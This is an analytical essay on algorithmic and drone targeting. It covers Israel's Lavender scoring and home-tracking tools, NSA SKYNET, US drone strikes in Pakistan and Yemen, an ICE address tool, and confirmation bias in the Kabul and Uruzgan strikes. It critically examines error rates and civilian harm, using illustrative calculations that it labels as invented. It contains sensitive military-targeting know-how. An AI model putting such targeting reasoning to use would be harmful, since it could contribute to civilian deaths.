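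+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) gives the fullest account of how the Israeli scoring tool Lavender worked. The investigation, conducted with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, is based on testimony from six intelligence officers. The army trained the software on data about people it regarded as members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender identified features those people shared, searched for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a similarity score from 1 to 100.

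Officers then treated people above a threshold as potential targets. Four sources said the software had marked as many as 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior fighters. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and judged that it had correctly identified 90 percent of them. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists, and officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence behind each name.

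One human check remained. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm from the voice that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women. At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch the error if a fighter had given his phone to his wife, but not if he had given it to his son.

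The Israeli military rejects this account. It denies using AI to identify militants. It told the Guardian that Lavender is a database and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack", and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. In a statement to +972 Magazine, it described its information systems as "auxiliary tools" that help officers incriminate targets, and denied that a kill list of tens of thousands existed.

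The magazine's reporters obtained footage and slides from a 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, which support its account of scores and thresholds. He described software that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He also stressed that people made the final decisions. The only evidence for the 37,000 names, the 90 percent result and the 20-second check is testimony.

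The officers' accounts are also not fully consistent. The sweeping approval reportedly came about two weeks into the war, but one source said mass bombing of junior fighters happened only in the first week or two. The military's description of its rules and the officers' testimony could both be accurate, since staff under pressure can fail to carry out the full examination a directive requires.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully test these claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the military used the tools, or what other intelligence it combined with them. To check the central claims, an investigator would need the sampled cases, a log of the thresholds and the analysts' notes on individual targets. The RUSI commentary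 adds that even if Lavender only correlates data, analysts would still need to know how reliable its correlations are.

### What a 90 percent result measures

If the sources reported the sample accurately, the 90 percent figure is Lavender's precision among the people it had flagged at one threshold. It does not measure how many real members the software missed, or its precision at another threshold. It also does not mean that each person on the list had a 90 percent chance of being a fighter.

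The sample is also a source of uncertainty. The investigation reports only that it contained several hundred people. For a sample of 300, the usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

The precision for the whole list could plausibly be anywhere between 86.6 and 93.4 percent. For 37,000 people, 90 percent precision means 3,700 mistakes, with a plausible range of about 2,400 to 5,000. This range covers only sampling error. It does not account for checkers who made mistakes or defined membership too broadly.

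An average can also hide large differences within the list. Suppose Lavender was right about 95 percent of 20,000 people with high scores and 84 percent of 17,000 people with scores closer to the threshold. It would have correctly identified 33,280 of the 37,000 people, or about 90 percent, but those in the lower-scoring group would be more than three times as likely to have been misidentified. If the scores contain any useful information, we should expect some difference of this kind.

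B. said that commanders constantly demanded more targets, and that on days without enough of them, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The length of the list also depended on how broadly "Hamas operative" was defined. When the definition was broad, according to B., the software began to list civil defense workers and police officers.

In the invented example, suppose that the army lowers the threshold to add 5,000 people, and that Lavender is right about 70 percent of them. Average accuracy for the longer list falls only to 87.6 percent. A second sample of 300 people could easily fail to show this drop, because it is smaller than the margin of error. To find out whether the lower threshold was acceptable, staff would have to sample only the people it had added.

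Some officers defended the reliance on averages. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source argued that an army at war has no time to investigate every junior fighter and must accept some errors. These arguments have some force, because human analysts also make mistakes and nobody has published an error rate for the older method. But checking junior targets one by one would have caught some errors that relying on averages did not.

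### Loose labels and borrowed phones

Software learns whatever definition of a member its training data contain. A source who had worked with the data science team said that the team's training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and civil defense workers. He objected that this made Lavender more likely to select other civilians who communicated in similar ways.

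The 90 percent check may not have caught this problem. According to the investigation, it measured whether Lavender had correctly identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas", which is not necessarily the same as membership of an armed wing. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defense worker as a correct result. The measured precision could then be 90 percent even if a much smaller share of the people Lavender flagged were fighters.

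Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool based on the same technology, uses positive-unlabeled learning. In this method, developers give the software examples of people they consider members and a much larger group whose status is unconfirmed, which includes both civilians and undiscovered members. Without confirmed civilians, the developers can't simply count how many civilians the software wrongly flags. They have to investigate cases or make assumptions, so the manual sample was especially important.

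Behavior that seems suspicious in peacetime may also become ordinary in war. In a 2021 book, the commander of Unit 8200 described a "target machine" that could raise a person's rating for changing phones every few months, moving often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. He did not name Lavender, and no public document lists the features it uses. If Lavender used the features he described, its scores would become less reliable as families fled their homes and lost or exchanged their phones, because moving and changing phones would be much more common among civilians than when the army collected its earlier data.

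Phones cause a further problem because the army may score one person's records and attack another person. The sources said Lavender sometimes flagged people whose phone had once belonged to an operative, as well as relatives of militants and people who shared an operative's name and nickname. A fighter might also give away his phone after the army had marked him. B. said most mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man".

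A sample that checked only whether the original owner belonged to Hamas would miss such cases. If Lavender was right about 90 percent of the owners, and 5 percent of the phones had since passed to non-members, the army would have the right person 85.5 percent of the time. The 5 percent is hypothetical, and nobody has published a real figure.

An army could find some of these errors after a strike and use them to correct the software. RUSI's commentary found no indication that the IDF was doing this, and cited +972 Magazine's claim that the IDF had stopped assessing the results of strikes on junior militants. If that is true, the IDF would never record most mistaken identifications, whatever rule it used to count the dead.

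### Small error rates in large populations

Outsiders can roughly check Lavender's accuracy against the reported size of its list. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) notes that before the war, US and Israeli estimates put the membership of Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000. If Lavender had been right about 90 percent of the 37,000 people on its list, it would have found 33,300 members, more than the highest of these estimates. Even if it had found every member, its precision would have been 81 percent with 30,000 members and 68 percent with 25,000.

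This does not prove that the 90 percent figure was wrong. Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad, who would account for part of the gap, and the pre-war estimates may have been too low. The army might also have checked its sample at a higher threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names. But a broad definition of "Hamas operative" would also produce such a gap.

Because of the base rate, software can make thousands of mistakes while being wrong about only a tiny share of the population. If 3,700 of the people on the list were not members, Lavender had wrongly flagged about one in 600 of Gaza's more than two million non-members.

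An earlier American program, SKYNET, had the same problem on a larger scale. National Security Agency (NSA) slides, leaked by former contractor Edward Snowden and published by journalists in 2015, describe software that searched the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. In one test, a version that found half of the known couriers wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other people. Across 55 million people, that would be 99,000 false alarms. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the software would find 500 of them, and only about half of 1 percent of the people it flagged would be couriers. An improved version wrongly flagged 0.008 percent, which would still produce 4,400 false alarms, and about 10 percent of the people flagged would be couriers.

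The slides also listed Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, as a high scorer and labeled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. His work involved travel and contact with militants, so his phone records could easily have resembled a courier's.

In 2016, critics writing in Ars Technica argued that the NSA had tested the software on too few known couriers, and suggested that it might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. The objection to the test follows from the slides. The claim about deaths is an inference, because the slides show that the NSA scored people and measured false alarms, but not that anyone died because of a score. A list that is 90 percent wrong can still help analysts decide whose records to examine next, but it would be disastrous as a list of people to attack.

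## Homes, vehicles and time of day

Striking people where they are easiest to detect increases harm to bystanders if they are easiest to detect when others are around. Nobody has measured whether this is true in a real campaign. The closest evidence comes from Israeli officers who explained why they struck men at home and from researchers who recorded what American drones hit in Pakistan.

### How software linked people in Gaza to their homes

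The Israeli army got names from Lavender's scores, but it also needed locations. The officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that everyone in Gaza could be associated with a private house, so the army's surveillance systems could link people to addresses automatically. Programs such as "Where's Daddy?" tracked thousands of people at once. When an alert showed that one of them had come home, a targeting officer marked the house for bombing.

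The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes. An officer had to confirm each commander's rank and find out where he lived and when he was there. Intelligence staff could do this for a few dozen men, but not for tens of thousands. The tracking software removed that limit. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

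The officers said the army struck homes partly because targets were easier to find there. One of them, whom the magazine calls A., said the army bombed Hamas members at home "without hesitation, as a first option", and that "it's much easier to bomb a family's home". Several officers distinguished these strikes from attacks on fighters using a civilian building as a base. In the strikes they described, nobody was conducting military activity from the house.

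The IDF denies any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, but this does not explain why officers who had already chosen a man might wait until he got home. The IDF also says its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target. But if the software sends alerts only about houses, an officer could assess every strike individually and still see only houses as options.

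An account by B., a senior officer, suggests that bystanders were usually present when an alert came. He said that after the first week of the war, the army lowered the number of civilians it would accept killing with each junior fighter from 15 to five. He said this made attacks very difficult because "if the whole family was home, we couldn't bomb it". The army later raised the number again. If the men had often been home alone, a limit of five would have made little difference. This is one officer's recollection, but it is the most direct public evidence that detectability and harm rose together in Gaza.

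### What Airwars counted in October 2023

Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* documents 606 incidents from October 7 to 31, 2023, in which explosive weapons reportedly killed or injured civilians. At least 5,139 civilians reportedly died, including at least 1,900 children and 1,213 women. More than nine in ten of these women and children died in residential buildings. The United Nations (2024) reported that about 80 percent of the deaths its human rights office had verified in Gaza occurred in residential buildings or similar housing.

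These figures fit the officers' account, but they could have other causes. Families under bombardment spend most of the day and night indoors, so most of the women and children killed would die at home even if the attackers ignored where people were. Airwars notes that extended families had typically gathered in whichever house or apartment block they thought safest, which put more people at risk in each building. When a named civilian died, an average of 14 relatives died too, compared with eight in the war of May 2021.

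Airwars records an incident only if a civilian was harmed, which also limits what its data can show about homes and vehicles. A missile that killed only two fighters in a car would not appear. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on houses and 100 on cars. Eighty of the house strikes kill five civilians each, as do ten of the car strikes, and the rest harm no civilians. The true averages are 4.0 civilians killed per house strike and 0.5 per car strike, but a researcher who knew only about the strikes that harmed civilians would calculate an average of five for both.

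Airwars assumes that a dead person was a civilian unless there is evidence otherwise. This could inflate the count of civilian men, but it hardly affects the count of women and children, so their share of deaths in homes is more reliable than the overall toll. The label "residential" does not indicate why the army struck a building, which might have contained a wanted man, a weapons store or nothing of military interest.

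Only 26 of the 606 incidents included public evidence that a militant had died. At least 522 civilians died in those 26 incidents, an average of about 20 each, compared with about nine in the average incident that killed civilians. Part of the difference may be because the death of a senior commander is more likely to become known, and the officers said the army accepted many more civilian deaths when it attacked such commanders. In the other 580 incidents, the army may have missed its target, chosen the wrong person, or killed a militant whose family and organization did not reveal his membership.

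### Houses and vehicles in Pakistan

Researchers tried to record every American drone strike in Pakistan, including those that killed only militants, so their data allow a comparison that the Gaza data do not. *Most US drone strikes in Pakistan attack houses*, a joint analysis by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and two groups of architectural researchers, reports that 61 percent of more than 380 strikes over ten years hit domestic buildings. At least 1,500 people died in those buildings, including at least 222 civilians.

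The Conversation's *New data shows drones killed hundreds of Pakistani civilians* gives the exact number of strikes as 383, which means about 234 were on houses. Those 234 strikes killed 222 civilians, an average of 0.95 per strike.

The Bureau's researchers calculated an average of 2.7 civilian deaths per strike on mosques and madrassas (religious schools), excluding one exceptionally deadly attack. They said this was nine times the rate for vehicles, which implies about 0.3 civilian deaths per vehicle strike. If a quarter of all strikes were on vehicles, the lowest share the researchers give, those strikes killed about 29 civilians.

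| Target | Strikes | Civilians killed (minimum) | Civilians killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | About 234 | 222 | 0.95 |
| Vehicles | About 96 | About 29 | 0.3 |
| Mosques and madrassas | 8 | 99 | 12.4 (2.7 without the deadliest strike) |
| All strikes, including other and unclear targets | 383 | 416 | 1.1 |

A strike on a house therefore killed about three times as many civilians as a strike on a vehicle. This estimate is rough because, as the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Get the data* (2014) explains, the team relied mostly on press reports, used the lowest figure in any range and classed a target as unclear when reports conflicted. A strike on March 16, 2011, for example, killed at least three people in either a vehicle or a house, so the team counted it as neither.

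Unreported deaths probably make the gap look smaller than it was. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that women's deaths were especially likely to go unreported, and women in the region were more likely than men to stay indoors. The civilian toll in houses is also low compared with the number of residents, and a typical strike on a house did not kill everyone who lived there. Mansur Mahsud, who directed the FATA Research Center in Islamabad, said 20 to 25 people normally lived in one of the walled family compounds common in the tribal areas.

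Comparing civilian deaths per strike may overstate the relative harm of house strikes, because they also killed more militants. They killed about 5.5 people each whom the researchers did not count as civilians, roughly six for every civilian. Vehicle strikes killed fewer civilians per militant if they killed at least two militants each on average. They probably did, since strikes on vehicles and on other or unclear targets, taken together, killed an average of more than four people each.

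### When the drones struck

Drones were twice as likely to strike a house at night as in the afternoon, while they hit vehicles mostly in the afternoon. The attacks followed the daily routine of their targets, who traveled by day and slept at home.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that evening strikes on houses were particularly deadly because families were likely to be home together. A German-born woman who survived a strike in 2010 told researchers that she and a friend were eating inside the house when a missile hit a group of men in the courtyard. Her brother-in-law and at least four other people died. Her two-year-old son was outside the walls only because his father had gone out to smoke.

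On the roads, by contrast, darkness reduced the danger to bystanders. The researchers found no confirmed civilian deaths in vehicle strikes at night. Mahsud explained that the Taliban did not let people leave home after dark without a valid reason, so civilians usually stayed off the roads. An attacker who chose when and where to strike based on expected harm to bystanders would therefore have favored vehicles at night and struck a house only when the family was out.

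It is unclear from the figures why the CIA struck houses so often. A man who spends 14 hours a day at home can be struck there at more times than on the road, so even an attacker who took the first opportunity, without comparing contexts, would hit mostly houses.

### Roads in Yemen and the move away from cars

In Yemen, American drones hit vehicles more often than any other kind of target, generally in sparsely populated areas outside towns. Chris Woods, a journalist who has written a book on the drone wars, told the Bureau that the CIA concentrated on vehicles moving between towns to limit collateral damage. On average, one civilian died for every two strikes in Yemen, compared with slightly more than one per strike in Pakistan.

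If Woods is right, the United States could find wanted men in places with fewer bystanders when it chose to. But the Yemen average of 0.5 was higher than the 0.3 for vehicles in Pakistan, so preferring vehicles does not guarantee a low toll. The countries also differ in terrain and in how militants behaved. Many militants in Pakistan gave up their vehicles, but the Bureau's researchers had not seen militants in Yemen do the same.

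Mahsud said militants in Pakistan used vehicles less once drones began to hit vehicles often, and that in many areas they now traveled on foot. Prison Photography (2014), a blog that quotes the text of the Bureau's interactive map, gives figures that fit his account. Vehicle strikes gradually became more common until 2011, when drones hit almost as many vehicles as buildings. In 2013 drones hit only three vehicles. The whole campaign had slowed by then, which explains part of the drop, but the share of strikes on houses was rising.

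Osama bin Laden anticipated this change in an October 2010 letter to his deputy Atiyah Abd al-Rahman about the danger to al-Qaeda members in Waziristan, where most of the strikes took place. He wrote that they could give up their cars, but the Americans would then "start focusing on houses", and more women and children would die. The Express Tribune's *Letters from Abbottabad* quotes the passage. Long War Journal's *Bin Laden advised relocation of some leaders to Afghanistan* (2012) dates the letter to October 21 and describes his instructions to move some leaders across the border. According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Secret cache of al Qaeda messages to Osama bin Laden* (2015), he also told followers to stop using cars and warned that the Americans could identify houses that unusual numbers of men visited.

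The letter shows that he expected the Americans to start striking houses, but it does not show that the CIA did so because militants had stopped using cars. It does suggest that a rule directing an army's strikes toward vehicles may protect bystanders only while the targets keep driving. As they learn to avoid driving, they become harder to detect on the road, and their homes may become the best remaining place to strike them.

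### More strikes on houses, almost no civilian deaths

Forensic Architecture (2014), a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, that worked on the Pakistan data, concluded that strikes moved from vehicles to homes and that civilian casualties rose as a result. That conclusion does not fit the 18 months before May 2014, when the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found no confirmed reports of civilian casualties even though the proportion of strikes on houses had risen. At the ten-year average of 0.95 civilian deaths per strike on a house, even ten such strikes would have killed nine or ten civilians.

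Unreported deaths may explain some of the change, since outside journalists had little access to the area. But access had been poor throughout the campaign, so reporting would have had to become much worse to hide a steady toll. The average per strike had also already fallen by 2010, the busiest year, when 128 strikes killed at least 84 civilians, or about two for every three strikes.

Mahsud attributed part of the improvement to a change in how residents behaved. In the early years, sympathetic families sometimes hosted militants and stayed in the house with them. Later, civilians usually left when militants came to stay. He said they could not refuse the militants but knew the house might be attacked. A house full of armed men could then be easy to identify and contain few or no bystanders, so the correlation between detectability and harm to bystanders would have weakened or reversed.

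The attackers also changed their methods. In October 2006, a strike flattened a madrassa in Chenegai and reportedly killed 81 people. In November 2013, a strike on a madrassa in Hangu destroyed a single room and killed at least six men, allegedly militants, although up to 80 students were reportedly in the building. The Pakistani politician Imran Khan claimed four children had died, but the Bureau's reporters could not confirm any civilian deaths. An unnamed US official denied that the target was a madrassa and called it a compound of the Haqqani network, an armed group allied with the Taliban. According to Woods, the United States had twice reduced the explosive power of its drones' missiles.

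By the time of the Bureau's report, US policy also included the near-certainty standard, which bars a strike unless officials are nearly certain that no civilian will be killed or injured. Policy, weapons and residents' behavior all changed within a few years, so the data cannot show how much each contributed. They show that an army can strike houses often without killing many civilians if few civilians are inside or the weapon reaches only part of the building. A blanket preference for vehicles is therefore a crude substitute for checking who is present.

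### Other reasons to strike a home

The IDF attributes civilian deaths in Gaza to Hamas placing its fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools. The officers partly agreed, telling +972 Magazine that tunnels ran under hospitals and schools and that fighters traveled in ambulances. This helps explain why civilians die when the army attacks a military position inside a building. It does less to explain their deaths in strikes on a man who has gone home to sleep, because the army could in principle wait until he leaves.

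But waiting works only if the army can find him somewhere else. A fighter who spends the day in a tunnel may be visible only when he visits his family. The list then contains one context, so ranking it by harm instead of detectability would change nothing. The army would have to decide whether to strike him at all.

That decision depends on how many civilian deaths commanders will accept. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed up to 15 or 20 for each junior fighter, where it had previously allowed none. The IDF denies that it made such assessments categorically. If the sources are right, the permissive limit was as important as the tracking software, because under a limit of zero, officers would have had to reject most of the same alerts.

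Cheap munitions made each strike on a home more destructive. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior fighters, to save more expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. The army did not strike junior fighters who lived in high-rise buildings, because destroying a single floor would have required a more expensive bomb. The IDF replied that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, and that pilots used onboard systems to drop the others accurately. A US intelligence estimate reported by CNN in December 2023 put the unguided share at about 45 percent. The choice of bomb mainly affects how many people die in a house, although unguided bombs are also poorly suited to hitting moving cars.

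Not knowing a target's exact location can also increase harm. B. said that early in the war, the army "took down four buildings" when it knew that the target was in one of them. Another source said the army authorized the killing of about 300 civilians to reach Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, and destroyed several buildings because it knew his position only roughly. More precise information might have saved people in the other buildings. Making targets easier to locate within a given setting can thus protect bystanders, even if choosing the setting where targets are easiest to find endangers them.

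The end of the mass strikes on junior fighters does not clearly separate these explanations. By spring 2024, bombing had damaged or destroyed most homes in Gaza and almost everyone had fled. The officers said this made it harder to use databases and tracking programs that relied on fixed addresses, and that the strikes had declined. This decline would be expected if the military had struck homes mainly because targets were easier to locate there, but the officers also cited American pressure and a wish to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. One of them said the mass strikes had stopped after only a week or two, which would be too early for the loss of homes to explain much.

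The strikes on buildings in Pakistan have rival explanations too. Forensic Architecture found that they escalated immediately after a suicide bomber attacked Camp Chapman, a CIA base in Afghanistan, in December 2009. The timing suggests retaliation or new urgency but does not establish either. The group also noted that the US military had begun using missiles that were better at penetrating walls and roofs. Such missiles would make a house a more practical target even if its occupants were no easier to find.

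The evidence that ease of finding targets affected the choice of where and when to strike is stronger for Gaza, where officers gave it as a reason. The evidence that strikes on houses were more dangerous to bystanders than strikes on vehicles is stronger for Pakistan, where researchers counted both.

### Address scores in immigration enforcement

Software that rates addresses is also used outside war. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported in January 2026 that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using a tool from the data company Palantir that maps people ICE might deport and gives a "confidence score" for each person's current address. Internal material showed that ICE used the tool to find places where many such people might live. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes testimony in a lawsuit over warrantless arrests that the tool's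 leads were generally "not accurate", and a judge's warning that the data could direct agents to people in the country lawfully. The US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* states that the tool's AI only extracts and standardizes addresses, that officers review the results, and that the results are not a principal basis for enforcement decisions. The judge restricted warrantless immigration arrests in Oregon in February 2026, and the government appealed in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. An address score resembles a detectability estimate because it rates the chance of finding one person at an address without counting who else agents may meet there. But the testimony does not show that agents chose any location because of its score, or that a high score led them to detain a bystander.

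## How longer observation can raise confidence without accuracy

When an army is unsure who someone is, more video often settles the question, but it can also make observers more confident in a mistake. In Kabul in 2021 and in the Afghan province of Uruzgan in 2010, American crews watched civilians for hours and became surer that the civilians were enemies.

### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

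On August 26, 2021, during the US evacuation from Afghanistan, a suicide attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. Three days later, a US drone strike killed ten civilians in the city. General Kenneth McKenzie, the regional commander, gave a timeline of the strike at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. Some conflicted with the drone footage. The reports repeatedly mentioned that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Afghanistan. Intelligence also identified a compound that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using, and on the morning of August 29 as many as six drones watched it.

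At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla arrived there. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organization. A team in Qatar, called a strike cell, followed him for the next eight hours.

| Time | What the drones showed | How the strike cell read it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men get out at the compound and take a bag from a third | Suspicious, because the airport bomber had used a computer bag |
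| 11:19 a.m. | Three men unload bags and jugs at another building | Possibly linked to a report, received at about that time, that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load the trunk at the same building | Explosives |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a courtyard and a man approaches it | An accomplice |

The building was the aid organization's office. The supposed explosives were water cans, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*.

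The courtyard was about three kilometers from the airport, the closest the car had been all day. At 4:53 p.m. a missile hit the car. McKenzie said the cell struck then because the car was stationary and it wanted to reduce the danger to civilians. He said it also set the missile to explode inside the car. But the car had stopped at Ahmadi's home. His children were rushing out to greet him, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*. The missile killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children. The youngest was two, according to a list of the dead from CIVIC, which works to protect civilians in war.

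The strike cell had reported only two adults at the scene. Investigators later found a child in footage from two minutes before the launch. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* reports that even on later review the child was not "100 percent obvious".

The cell also took the large fireball as evidence of explosives in the car. McKenzie's investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely caused the fireball. Within days of the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, called it "righteous". The Pentagon defended the strike until after a New York Times investigation strongly suggested that the victims had no terrorist links. McKenzie conceded the mistake on September 17.

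### What the inspector general found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, then led a 45-day inquiry. His team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved. The military classified his report, but the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarizes it on one page. He found that the car had posed no threat, though those involved had sincerely believed it was an imminent one. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns, and found no violation of law, including the law of war.

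Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes and to interpret new evidence in its favor. Said told reporters that the intelligence had probably been sound and that the mistake was connecting it to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. McKenzie had been surer of the house, saying that it was definitely associated with ISIS-K and that the group fired rockets from there or nearby the next day. Both men agreed that the car was the wrong one, and Said told reporters, "We actually never ended up tracking the actual Toyota Corolla."

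The communication problem was partly technical. The teams operating the drones could give the strike cell additional context only through a secure chat.

Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias, better sharing of information during an operation, and a review of how crews check for civilians before a strike. CBS News reported that the procedures would include a "red team", people whose job is to argue against the prevailing interpretation. A red team could help if it asks what an aid worker's day would look like from above, but it would help less if its members accept that the first house belonged to ISIS-K and argue only about the jugs.

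### When five clues are worth one

McKenzie said that over a day of watching, "you begin to build probabilities", and spoke of the "cumulative force" of the intelligence. He gave no figures, but a calculation with made-up numbers can show where such reasoning goes wrong.

Suppose one in every hundred white Corollas seen at suspicious places belongs to attackers. The odds that any one of them is hostile are then 1 to 99. Suppose also that the watchers notice five clues, each three times as likely if the car is hostile as if it is innocent. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, each clue triples the odds if the clues are independent:

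1/99 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243/99

Odds of 243 to 99 equal a probability of about 71 percent. The first clue raises the probability from 1 percent to only 3 percent, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the other four clues.

Now suppose that all five clues rest on one mistaken belief, such as that the driver began his day with terrorists. An analyst who believes this may see explosives in any heavy container and an accomplice in any man who walks up to the car. The analyst would read those scenes the same way if the driver were an aid worker, so they don't help distinguish an aid worker from a terrorist. The five clues should then count as only one, which makes the odds 3 to 99 and the probability about 3 percent, but an analyst who counts all five will still believe it is 71 percent.

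Similarly, the 60 threat reports were good reasons to think that someone would attack the airport, but they should not be counted as 60 reasons to think that Ahmadi would.

Watching for longer can make the mistake worse. Suppose a hostile driver does something suspicious in 90 percent of hours and an innocent one in 30 percent, and that the hours are independent. A suspicious hour then triples the odds that the driver is hostile, as before. A quiet hour should cut those odds to one-seventh, because an innocent driver is seven times as likely to have one. An analyst who counts both kinds of hour will usually reach the right answer with enough watching, but one who counts only the suspicious hours can only become more confident that the driver is hostile. An innocent driver has a 6 percent chance of at least five suspicious hours in eight hours of watching, and an 89 percent chance in 24.

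If commanders make confidence the objective, a team that counts evidence this way can reach any required level by watching long enough. The team may also have no one to compare its suspect with. McKenzie said the strike cell tracked other people that day but lacked the resources to track any of them as closely as Ahmadi. So it had no equally close view of ordinary drivers, who might also have spent the day carrying bags and jugs around Kabul.

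### A strike in self-defense and one prepared over days

McKenzie insisted this was "not a rushed strike", but also said his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to follow a car, but the team had no record of what its driver did on other days.

In a typical counterterrorism strike, analysts spend days or longer building that record. The Kabul team acted in self-defense against a threat it thought imminent and needed only "reasonable certainty" that the car was hostile. American troops were confined to the airport, so nobody could check on the ground. McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to meet a higher standard, and Said limited his recommendations to urgent defensive strikes in cities.

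More days of observation would probably have helped in Ahmadi's case. A week of video might have shown him driving repeatedly to the same office, and would have given someone time to find out whose office it was. That information would have been especially valuable because it did not depend on how anyone interpreted the video. But a team that noted only suspicious acts would also have found more of them in a week.

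Steven Kwon, the president of Ahmadi's employer, asked in a statement released by the ACLU how the military could follow an aid worker for eight hours without working out who he was or why he was at a US aid organization's office. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU said that such errors were "all too common" in US lethal strikes, and that the recommendations would not prevent another. Micah Zenko told The Intercept that the pressure after the airport attack had primed everyone to look for another car bomb. He accepted that this made the strike unusual, but said investigators had made the same recommendations many times before and that the military never discusses the underlying intelligence.

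Adam Schiff, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, doubted that the findings provided "real accountability". In December 2021, two senior commanders reviewed Said's report and recommended no accountability measures, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kabul airstrike*.

### The convoy in Uruzgan

In the earlier case, on February 21, 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops were searching the village of Khod for a Taliban explosives factory. They intercepted calls for insurgents to gather and attack them. A few miles away, the crew of an American aircraft noticed three vehicles driving toward the village in the dark.

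A Predator drone crew in Nevada took over the surveillance, while image analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video. After about three and a half hours, helicopters destroyed the vehicles, which were carrying more than 30 civilians. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, explains that the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were traveling together at night for safety. US investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders named 23, including boys aged three and four.

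Drone Wars UK's *Drones and the ‘propensity to kinetic action’* (2012) quotes the report of Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US inquiry. McHale found that the drone crew had a "propensity/bias for kinetic operations", meaning attacks, and wrote that they emphasized signs of hostility while "downplaying or ignoring information to the contrary". When the screeners identified children, the pilot and camera operator replied, "Bullshit". When the passengers got out to pray, the pilot took it as proof that they were Taliban: "Praying? I mean seriously, that's what they do."

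The vehicles soon turned west, away from the village. The screeners thought the drivers were trying to leave the area, but the crew thought they were trying to outflank the soldiers. If driving toward the soldiers and driving away from them both count as signs of an attack, the direction of travel isn't evidence of an attack.

The crew also reported three rifles, and the screeners agreed, but nobody found a weapon afterward. The screeners' agreement was weaker evidence because they were relying on the same fuzzy video. The intercepted calls came from a separate source, and according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, the crew took them as confirmation that insurgents were in the convoy. But like the threat reports in Kabul, the calls were evidence of danger in the area and did not show who was in these vehicles.

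Unlike the strike cell in Kabul, the crew had screeners telling it that children were present. After long negotiation with the screeners, the description changed from children to "adolescents", and the controller on the ground remarked that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The crew did not mention children or adolescents when it handed the target to the helicopters. The helicopter pilots testified that they would not have fired without further clearance if they had known.

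Such omissions can change the estimate considerably. Suppose, in the invented example, that two further reports are each three times as likely for a civilian convoy as for a hostile one. They would lower the probability that the convoy is hostile from 71 percent to 21 percent, but a commander who never receives them would still be given the 71 percent estimate.

The commander on the ground had waited for hours before approving the attack, and McHale credited him with "tactical patience". But McHale concluded that the crew's inaccurate reports and poor analysis by two command posts had "wasted" that time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) records that General Stanley McChrystal reprimanded four officers, admonished two more and asked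 the Air Force to investigate the crew.

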